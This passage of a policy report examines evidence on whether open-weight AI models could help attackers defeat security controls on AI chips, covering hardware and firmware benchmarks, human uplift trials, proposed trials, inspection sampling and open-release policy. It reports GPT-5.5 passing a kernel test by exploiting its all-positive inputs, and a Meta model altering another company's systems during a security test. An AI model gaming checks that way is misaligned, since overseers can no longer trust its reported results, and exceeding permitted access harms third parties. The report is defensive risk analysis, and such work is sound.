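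Cui and colleagues emphasise that open and hosted models differ more on hardware than on software. The models' scores spanned less than 8 percentage points on a common software benchmark but 23 on HWE-Bench. However, the weaker open models account for most of that 23-point spread, and some of it could be due to the models running inside different agent programs. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by running several models in the same program, OpenHands, where GPT-5.2 solved 34% of the issues and Qwen3-Coder solved 32%. The agent program made a much larger difference, since Qwen3-Coder solved only 5.5% in the least effective one. OpenHands is free to download, so an attacker could use it too.

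The models' skill at software did not carry over well to hardware. Qwen3-Coder with OpenHands solved 70% of the problems in the software benchmark, more than twice its score on hardware. Models often edited the file where the symptom appeared even though the fault was elsewhere, or wrote a repair that ignored how signals change from one clock cycle to the next. Good results on browsers and company networks therefore probably overstate what the same models could do with a chip design.

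### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

An attacker has to find bugs without a report describing them. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested something closer to this by giving models one small circuit at a time, with its specification, and asking whether the circuit was correct. Half of the 228 circuits had a bug, so guessing would score about 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model, was right 97% of the time, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b was right 92%.

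The open model, gpt-oss-120b, missed only 1.8% of the faulty circuits, but it also rejected 14.9% of the correct ones. False alarms matter more in a real design, where most circuits are sound. If 10 circuits out of 1,000 were faulty, the model would flag about 10 faulty circuits and 148 sound ones at these rates. Only 6% of its warnings would be correct, compared with about 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Someone with the design and a simulator could dismiss false alarms quickly, but someone with only the chip might spend days on each.

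Most of the bugs in this test were ordinary mistakes by other language models, not security flaws. Mahmud also found that, on the same 42 designs, models missed 5.6% of these real bugs but only 1.8% of artificial ones made by changing a single operator. Tests that rely on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well models find real ones.

Hardware security competitions rely on planted flaws too. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 50 flaws that competition organisers had inserted into OpenTitan. Because the original design is public, a model can find a flaw by detecting what has changed. With access to the original, the models found 75–83% of the flaws. The researchers then rewrote the code so that it worked the same way but looked different. The models still found about half of the flaws, but only 15% of their reports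 were correct, down from almost 70%.

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly comparing code instead of reasoning about security. That seems largely right, but the rewritten code contained deliberate distractions that an ordinary commercial design would not have. For a commercial design, the 15% may therefore be too low, while the 75–83% is clearly too high. Rostami and colleagues did not test open-weight models.

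Small models seem to be of little use here. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) found that most small and medium-sized models detected flaws poorly without extra reference material, though it tested them on only 14 cases. A reseller with modest equipment might be able to run only models of this size, but someone with a few diverted AI chips could run much larger ones.

### Compiled firmware

Compiled firmware consists of machine instructions, without the names and comments that help people read code. Working out what it does means recovering what each piece of data represents and how the functions depend on each other. *REBENCH* (2026) tests how well language models recover names and data types in 96 compiled projects, a task that proved difficult for them.

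A model also needs to understand how functions work together, because one function may check permission while another performs the protected operation. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) was designed to test reasoning across functions because many earlier benchmarks cover only local understanding. Both benchmarks use general programs, so neither measures how well a model would understand the firmware of a GPU's security processor.

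Some studies of actual firmware are very small. The survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists one that used only six samples, in which GPT-4 suggested names for firmware functions. Anthropic's experts used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in drivers and network devices, which is better evidence that an open model can help with low-level code but doesn't show how it would perform on a chipmaker's secret firmware.

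### Programs for AI chips

Models have had more practice with kernels, the programs that run on GPUs. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a model has to write a kernel that does the same calculation as PyTorch, a standard AI software library, but faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Nvidia H200 chips with stricter checks. GPT-5.5's kernels ran at 1.43 times PyTorch's speed on average under the usual checks, but at only 0.88 times under the stricter ones.

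The earlier score was too high mainly because the usual rules compared the kernels with PyTorch running in a slow setting. Some kernels also exploited flaws in the test. One operation was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but all the test numbers were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged and appeared to be 374 times faster. Kimi K2.6, the only open-weight model in the comparison, wrote correct kernels for 96% of the simplest problems and 78% of the most complex. They ran at 0.32 to 0.62 times PyTorch's speed, depending on difficulty.

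Even real gains in kernel speed can shrink in use. In *FastKernels* (2026), kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation made complete AI models at most 1.25 times faster, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels worked without changes. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) found that language models' performance differed greatly between types of AI chip, so skill with Nvidia's chips may not carry over to another maker's.

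Kernels use the chip's documented functions and don't need access to its keys or security firmware, so these scores are poor evidence of whether a model could help defeat a control. They are more relevant to developers such as Tencent that try to get more out of the chips they are allowed to buy. A model that wrote much faster kernels would make diverted chips less valuable, but the 2026 results suggest only modest gains so far.

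### Why a real AI accelerator is different

Someone with a diverted chip would not normally have its Verilog code, because chipmakers keep it secret. The benchmarks for writing, repairing and reviewing circuits all give the model this kind of code, so their results apply most directly to the chipmaker's own engineers and to anyone who has stolen the files. The results would also apply to flexHEGs, whose designers want the whole design to be open. For other attackers, the scores show mainly that a model understands how such circuits work in general.

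Secrecy also leaves models with less training data. Pinckney and colleagues note that much design knowledge never leaves the industry, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that standard collections of code contain 100 to 1,000 times fewer files in Verilog and its successor SystemVerilog than in Python.

Many public designs are also simpler than an AI accelerator. In HWE-Bench, the best model repaired over 90% of the bugs in two small processor cores but only 64% in OpenTitan, which has about 1.5 million lines of code. It repaired a similar share, 63%, in Rocket Chip, which has only 47,000 lines but where an error in one component often shows up in another. An AI accelerator has many interacting components, so these scores probably overstate how well models would do on one, even with access to its design.

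Quick, harmless feedback from a simulator helps models a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a simulation in 27% of its successful attempts at CVDP's harder problems but in only 8% of its failed ones. Cui and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps within six hours. If each attempt on a physical chip took a day, 500 attempts would take more than 16 months. If one attempt in 50 destroyed the chip, the work would also destroy ten chips, worth $500,000 at the smuggled H100 price of $50,000 each.

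The tests may also understate in other ways how much models could help an attacker. Most of the open models tested on chip code are older than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and they worked without human guidance. An attacker could give a newer model many attempts, have a specialist sort through its suggestions, and stop after finding one usable flaw. Because the weights are open, the attacker could also train the model further on chip designs.

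Open models have an advantage for people who work with secret designs. Liparulo (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, explains that confidentiality often prevents hardware engineers from using hosted models. Someone with stolen design files would have an even stronger reason to keep them off a provider's servers. Liparulo tested seven open models in a replica of a company's design tool, and the strong ones made nearly all the tool calls that the tasks required. The tasks were routine edits, so the results are little evidence of how well the models can find flaws.

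None of these benchmarks covers physical laboratory work on an advanced chip, such as opening its package, taking measurements or altering a circuit. Zou and colleagues stop before the circuit's physical layout because they could not reproduce the later stages reliably. The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can reconstruct a secret design from a finished chip, or defeat a control on an unfamiliar AI accelerator from start to finish.

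## Whether people achieve more with a model's help

A model's test score doesn't measure how much the model would help someone defeat a chip control, because that person would choose what to ask, judge the answers and do whatever the model can't. Researchers have compared how people perform with and without a model in biology, hacking and programming, but apparently never on chip controls.

### What a fair comparison needs

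Researchers should decide at random who gets the model. If people choose for themselves, the more skilled or motivated may choose to use it, and the model will appear to have caused their better results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where the developers who took up AI tools early had already been far more productive than their colleagues.

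A trial should also give the people without a model the search engines, forums and videos they would normally have. Leaving them with nothing would exaggerate the uplift. Keeping AI out of this group's work is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI and that people in the control group can use a chatbot after hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a provider may update its model during a study, and recommends fixing the version.

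Finally, someone who writes more code with a model has not necessarily achieved more. For a chip control, the outcome that matters is whether the user gets the chip to run without permission or report a false location.

### Manual work in a laboratory

The best evidence on manual skill comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had to complete five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and hosted models from Anthropic, Google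 DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

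Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, this means about 28% would succeed with a model, with a range of 15% to 52%. The result is consistent with moderate harm, no effect or a large benefit, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

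The participants with models did get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The models helped much less with choosing the right DNA fragments, because they often gave wrong sequences and a novice could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to do the steps by hand.

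An attacker opening a chip's enclosure would need a similar mix of written advice and practical skill, but would have fewer chances, since a mistake can destroy the chip. There are also far fewer public videos of such work than of basic laboratory technique. A model could therefore be more useful, because the alternatives are worse, or less useful, because it has had less to learn from. The trial can't show which is true. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

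Novices seem to gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were just over four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The tasks and participants differed from those in Hong's trial, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much less a model helps with lab work than with computer work. But the results support the view that a model would help more with a chip's firmware than with its enclosure.

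Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should produce such figures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a laboratory protocol on volunteers, recommends describing how a model changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a statistically significant effect. Such a description could help a chip designer by showing which parts of the work a model takes over, but a government deciding how long a control is likely to last would still need an estimate of how often people succeed.

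### Trials on hacking tasks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking by people below expert level, which the UK's AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks. Half had hosted models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

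Most of the differences between participants with and without a model were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical experience. On the harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without a model. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests the models helped them get started more than finish. This kind of help would do little for someone attacking a chip control, because only a complete break unlocks the chip.

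Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures include only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. If models helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the true gain in speed would be larger than these figures.

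RAND's follow-up suggests that these results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out commands on their own. Using the hosted models Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved all the challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no specialist knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The people in the original trial had up to eight hours and used their models as chatbots.

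Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is plausible, but they tested an agent rather than novices. An agent's test score is better evidence of how much it helps people when it can do the whole job alone, because the user only has to start it. With a chip, the user may still have to connect equipment to the device and tell whether an apparent success is real.

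The only uplift study of hacking with an open-weight model, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), is much older. In it, 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, both novices and experts, attempted simulated attacks, first with a search engine and then with Meta's Llama 3 405B as well. The model did not significantly improve how much of the attacks they completed, and it helped novices only marginally.

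The study compared results before and after people had the model's help, so practice could have improved the second set of results, or a harder second challenge could have worsened them. Wan and colleagues say that success varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. Meta also had an interest in finding that a model it was about to give away posed little risk. Llama 3 405B is far weaker than today's open models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

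A smaller study of defensive work, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), had 58 people detect fraudulent emails or network intrusions. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. Sorting messages is very different from studying firmware, but the result shows that non-experts can use a model's advice on a security task that is narrow enough.

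It is unclear whether novices or experts gain more. RAND's figures suggest that novices do, whereas a hacking contest run by the company Hack The Box suggests that experts do. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as 958 teams without them. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less-skilled teams did worse. The contest did not assign agents at random, and better-organised teams may have been more likely to use them. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits if skill still matters.

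Both patterns could be real. A chatbot can explain the basics to a beginner, and RAND's easiest challenge probably left experienced people little room to improve. An agent produces large amounts of work that somebody has to direct and check, which suits an expert. Defeating a chip control is closer in difficulty to the harder tasks. A smuggling network that already employs a firmware engineer may therefore gain more from a good open model than a reseller without such an engineer, at least until agents can do the whole job.

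### What software developers gained

There is more evidence on programming than on hacking, and programming overlaps with firmware analysis. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers mostly used hosted Claude models. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

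This result is now out of date. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February 2026. The study began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| METR's estimate | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
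| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. METR considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, but thinks AI probably helps these developers more than it did in early 2025.

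Experts were no better than the developers at judging uplift in advance. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks in the first METR trial by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. In a forecasting study that accompanied Hong's trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of novices to complete the core laboratory tasks with a model and 12% without one. These errors matter because risk analysts often have no trial to rely on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) converts a model's scores on hacking tests into estimates of uplift partly by asking security experts. A similar estimate for chip controls would need a very wide margin of error.

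Observational studies cover many more people over longer periods than trials do, but are worse at ruling out other causes. One such study, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after adopting hosted AI tools. The developers' company told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using the tools and kept growing. The company came close to its target only in the tenth month.

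The researchers found that the added pull requests were larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests. The company also didn't have to undo changes more often. However, each reviewer had to check about twice as many changes. Because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, the researchers don't claim to know the exact size of the effect.

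The gain built up over months, so a trial lasting a few days could miss much of what a patient team attacking a chip would eventually achieve. The gain also came mostly from work on newer code, with very little on old code. Studying a chip manufacturer's unfamiliar firmware is probably more like working on old code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code written with AI tools led to finished products. It used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, ending with agents that work unattended, developers saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the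 number of new apps rose but total app use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks at the stages that still need people. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two counted equally, which is an assumption for illustration, output would be

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

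where *X* is the work AI speeds up, *H* is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. No further increase in *X* can push the gain above 26% unless people also do more.

Breaking a chip control is more like producing a software release than making a code change, because the whole thing has to work. But an attacker needs only one working break and doesn't have to satisfy customers or colleagues. The bottlenecks would more likely be getting equipment and sample chips, and checking false leads.

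### From hosted models to open ones

Almost all of this evidence concerns hosted models. None of the studies that measured uplift in hacking, laboratory work or programming compared hosted models with open-weight ones.

| Study | Design | Models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People assigned at random | Hosted | Internet without AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | People assigned at random | Hosted | No AI |
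| Becker and colleagues | Tasks assigned at random | Mainly hosted | No generative AI |
| Wan and colleagues | Same people, before and after | Open-weight | Search engine |
| He and colleagues | Observational | Hosted | Same developers before adoption |
| Demirer and colleagues | Observational | Mainly hosted | Similar developers a year earlier |

*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* describes a study of people reverse engineering software with a model's help. This task is closer to firmware analysis than any of those above, but the study's default model was also a hosted one, GPT-4o.

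Applying the hosted results to open models requires assuming that, after a capability lag of some months, an open model gives people the same help as the hosted model it matches. Open models have probably already overtaken those in RAND's human trial. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 is newer than any model RAND's participants used. Open models could probably also solve many of RAND's challenges, although GLM-5.2 did less well on long attacks.

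However, AISI calculates the lag from test scores. Using it to apply a trial's result to an open model assumes that equal scores mean equal uplift, an assumption that trials are meant to avoid. Refusals alone could make it wrong. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a question, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further attempts. They would not have had this problem with an open model that doesn't refuse. But a novice may find it much harder to set up and privately run a large open model than to use a website.

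Because of these opposing effects, openness could add a lot of uplift or almost none. Wan and colleagues compared an open model with no model, so their study can't show what the volunteers would have achieved with a hosted one. Likewise, the trials of hosted models can't show what participants would have achieved with an open one.

### A trial that could isolate openness

A trial of whether open weights make a difference would need at least three groups, all trying to defeat the same control on a purpose-built test device. Every group would have standard tools for studying firmware and internet access without AI. One group would also have an open-weight model on a private computer, another would have the best available hosted model with its normal safeguards, and the third would have no model. The main outcome would be whether participants got the device to run a harmless program without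 permission. The researchers would also record how long each attempt took and how many devices it ruined.

To keep the trial safe, the device should share no code, keys or circuits with any commercial chip, and its designers should plant the weaknesses themselves. Participants would work under supervision and return the devices afterwards. The researchers would publish success rates but no methods. Hong and colleagues had biosecurity and national security experts assess the risks of publishing their trial. A chip trial would need a similar review.

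Cost is probably the biggest obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. Suppose that 10% would succeed with no model, 30% with a hosted model and 40% with an open one. About 30 people per group would be enough to show that the open model helps, but about 350 would be needed to show that it helps more than the hosted one. Three groups of 350 would make the trial almost seven times as large as RAND's or Hong's. With the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims, each group would need about 600.

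Researchers could use fewer participants by measuring progress in steps, or by giving each participant several devices and changing the type of help each time. But with several devices, people carry what a model taught them on one device over to the next. Researchers should at least choose the tasks themselves, so that participants can't withhold tasks they would rather do with AI, as METR's participants did.

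Volunteers in a legal study have nothing to hide, so they would use a monitored service that a smuggler might avoid altogether. The provider's ordinary filters and account bans should therefore stay on for the hosted group, and even then the trial might understate how much openness helps a criminal. A fourth group could use the same open model through a monitored service, which would separate the effects of privacy and compliance from differences in capability. A fifth could have money to consult a firmware engineer, since the added uplift from openness also depends on the help an attacker could hire.

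The researchers should test novices and firmware engineers in separate groups, because the evidence conflicts on which group gains more. That would double the number of participants again. The researchers could keep the open model's exact weights and repeat its part of the trial years later, but a provider might have changed or withdrawn the hosted model by then.

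## What the evidence means for relying on chip-level controls

A government deciding whether to rely on a chip control has to judge from indirect evidence. It needs to consider how long the control must last, which attackers would benefit from open-weight models, whether chipmakers can find flaws first, and whether anyone would detect a successful attack.

### How long a control has to last

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip works for about three years, but someone who can't legally buy a replacement may well keep a diverted chip longer. If a chip is used for five years after it goes on sale, and its designers finalised the circuits a year before the sale date, those circuits would have to withstand models released up to six years after the design was fixed.

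AI models can improve a lot between a chip's design and the end of its use. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The H100's designers could not have checked its circuits with anything like today's models, yet smugglers were still dealing in the chips in 2025.

Open-weight models trail hosted ones by roughly half a year at hacking, which is short compared with the six years between a chip's final design and its last day in use. On that last day, an attacker's open model would be about as good as the best hosted model from five and a half years after the design was final. Even if the lag grew to two years, the open model would match the best hosted model from four years after that point. Delaying open models would therefore do very little to protect a chip's circuits over its whole life.

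The lag is more useful for firmware. If a maker issues updates every three months, a six-month lag gives it time for two rounds of repairs to flaws found with the best hosted models before attackers have an equally capable open model. How much this helps depends on which part of the control has the flaw.

| Part of the control | Can the maker or authority change it after sale? | Effect on a diverted chip |
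|---|---|---|
| Server that checks locations or issues licences | Yes, at any time | The holder can't prevent the change |
| Updatable firmware | Yes | The holder can refuse the update, unless the chip stops working without it |
| The chip's own key | No, but the authority can stop trusting it | A reporting control flags the chip, which keeps running; a licensing control can deny it new licences |
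| Boot code and circuits | No | The flaw lasts as long as the chip |

Boot code is the first code a chip runs when switched on. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither this code nor the chip's circuits can be changed after manufacturing, so a flaw in either stays in every device and makers have to find it before release. If many chips share a key, revoking it means the authority stops trusting honest owners' chips too.

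The timing argument is weaker for breaks that come late, since newer chips make old ones less valuable. If the value of a chip's work fell by a hypothetical 30% a year, an attacker who defeated a blocking control after one year would still get 64% of the chip's five-year value, but one who took three years would get only 21%. A blocking control that fails in its fourth year may therefore have already kept most of the chip's value from the attacker. This doesn't apply to a reporting control, which lets the chip work at full speed from the start.

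### Who would need an open-weight model

A state or company that builds strong models can use them without refusals and before anyone else has them. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and China is a main target of the chip controls. Some of the organisations that most want restricted chips would therefore keep their access to strong models even if nobody published model weights again.

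Moonshot may not have needed to defeat a chip control to train Kimi K3. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk says, citing the White House, that Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If so, Moonshot used advanced American chips that never entered China to produce a model that anyone can download, including people who want to study chip controls.

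Chinese buyers who don't build models could also use a Chinese company's hosted model. An American provider has good reason to close the account of someone attacking US export controls, but a Chinese provider may not care, and a large customer could perhaps negotiate private access. There is no public evidence on how Chinese providers treat such requests. If the providers allow them, open weights would give these buyers more privacy and the freedom to retrain the model, but little extra capability.

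Open weights probably matter most to smaller firms and groups outside China, such as a dealer in Malaysia who wants to avoid a monitored AI service and can't arrange a private one. These groups are also the least likely to have laboratory equipment or spare chips, so they would mostly be limited to attacking firmware and licence checks.

These smaller groups could still do a lot of damage by finding a reusable way to defeat the controls and sharing it. Suppose each person able to search for one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If open models raised the number of people to 2,000, the chance would be 86%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how openness could matter even if it gave each person only a small chance of success. But a hobbyist who publishes a method also alerts the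 maker, which can then repair firmware or revoke keys, whereas a smuggling network would keep its method secret.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Makers can use the strongest hosted models to search for flaws before a design is finished, and there is now direct evidence that this works on security hardware. Mjolnir is a system of AI agents that examines the firmware and circuits of roots of trust. One agent first summarises the project's design and which inputs each part should trust. Other agents then search the files for flaws, a reviewer agent rejects weak findings, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest with the project's own test tools.

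MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir on six sets of firmware and circuit code from the open-source projects Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed that 64 of the findings were security-relevant bugs they hadn't known about, including five in OpenTitan's circuits. Each run cost between $7.62 and $180, which is trivial for a chipmaker. Three projects use Mjolnir routinely, and it checked more than 800 proposed code changes in four months.

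The 64 findings represent fewer than 64 distinct ways to break a chip. More than half came from repeated scans of the same firmware with three different models, so the total counts some bugs more than once. It also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. Several of the researchers work or used to work on root-of-trust hardware, which gives them expertise but also an interest in the tool's success.

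Mjolnir also missed many bugs. In a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, all fixed after the models' training data ended, the best run found 17. With a weaker model, Mjolnir initially found 18, but its own reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Repeated scans helped, because 16 of the 25 distinct issues found across five scans with the same model appeared in only one of them.

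A maker has to find nearly every serious flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one. If a design starts with *N* exploitable flaws, the maker finds each with probability *d*, and an attacker finds each remaining one with probability *a*, the chance that the attacker succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ᴺ.

With 20 flaws and *a* = 10%, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw the maker missed is 88% if the maker finds nothing, 64% if the maker finds half, and 18% if the maker finds 90%. If the maker finds half and a later model raises *a* to 30%, the attacker's chance is 96%. The formula treats every flaw as equally hard to find, but the ones the maker missed are probably harder than average, so these figures may be too pessimistic. They suggest that finding half the flaws is not nearly enough for a control that can't be repaired.

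Makers have the full design and a simulator, which most attackers lack, so *Mjolnir* is better evidence of what makers can do than of what attackers can. Makers of an openly published control, such as a flexHEG, would lose part of this advantage, especially since Mjolnir itself is public.

Chipmakers also have engineers who can tell whether a reported flaw is real and can show AI agents how to check, which an inexperienced attacker can't do. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes how agents searched for flaws in the real firmware of small embedded devices. The agents reported false positives and could not pinpoint flaws correctly unless human operators specified how to validate them.

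Open-weight models may help defenders too. MacDonald and colleagues tested only hosted models, but they suggest that projects unable to share their code could run open-weight ones locally. Whenever a much stronger open model appears, a chipmaker could also use it to rerun its search for flaws and learn what attackers are likely to find. At under $200 a scan, the main cost would be the engineers' time.

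### Detecting tampering that the chip did not prevent

A control may still be useful if the chip can't stop tampering, as long as an inspector finds the tampering later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that devices that resist tampering completely are much harder to build than devices that leave evidence of it. Ansari compares the second approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs that a country has broken its nuclear commitments.

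Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If the owner of a large data centre has altered 5% of its chips, and an inspector examines 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%,

provided that the inspection never misses tampering. The result barely depends on the size of the data centre, so 60 inspections work almost equally well for 10,000 chips and for 100,000. But the number needed rises quickly if the owner has altered fewer chips or the inspection is unreliable.

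| Share of chips altered | Inspections for a 95% chance, if none misses | Inspections for a 95% chance, if half miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

False alarms are a problem too. If an inspection wrongly flags 1% of untampered chips, an honest owner who submits 60 of them has a 45% chance of having at least one flagged. Inspectors would need a second, more careful test before accusing anyone.

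A company with a lot to lose might be deterred by less than a 95% chance of being caught. One that would lose 20 times what it could gain should be deterred by any risk above 5%. If it altered 5% of its chips, inspecting two at random would give an almost 10% chance of catching it. Inspections would not deter a smuggler, who would never let the inspector in.

Inspectors need to choose chips at random, because if the owner knows which 60 they will check, the chance of finding an altered one can fall to zero. The Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits, but Rehman argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

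The inspector also needs a reliable list to choose from, because sampling only the chips on display would never reveal that others have gone to China. A central registry of chips and their owners would solve this, since the inspector could pick 60 serial numbers and ask to see those exact chips. If 5% of the registered chips had gone missing, the chance of picking at least one of them would again be about 95%. The chips should also sign a reply, because serial numbers are easy to copy onto replicas. IAPS expects location checks to work better alongside a central registry.

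Inspection is least reliable against firmware changes, which are probably the kind of attack that models help with most. Opening an enclosure leaves marks, but changing only the firmware may leave none, and altered firmware may return false readings to the inspector. If 5% of chips had altered firmware and an inspection caught only one such change in five, examining 60 chips would have a 45% chance of detecting any tampering. Inspectors would need a way to check the firmware that doesn't depend on the firmware itself.

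### The dispute over open release

Governments worried about how people use open models could try to limit their release, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a strong case against policies that single them out. Anyone can examine how an open model works internally, while only the developer's staff can do so for a hosted one. Open models also let companies adapt and run AI on their own machines, and they keep a few large providers from controlling the market. Brookings expects that a US ban on Chinese models would give American developers less incentive to innovate and might lead other countries to retaliate.

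Brookings accepts that open models lack the guardrails of hosted ones, but says guardrails can also stop defenders, as they did at Hugging Face in July. Access to hosted models can also end suddenly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

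MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but objects that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from testing the model as thoroughly as it otherwise would.

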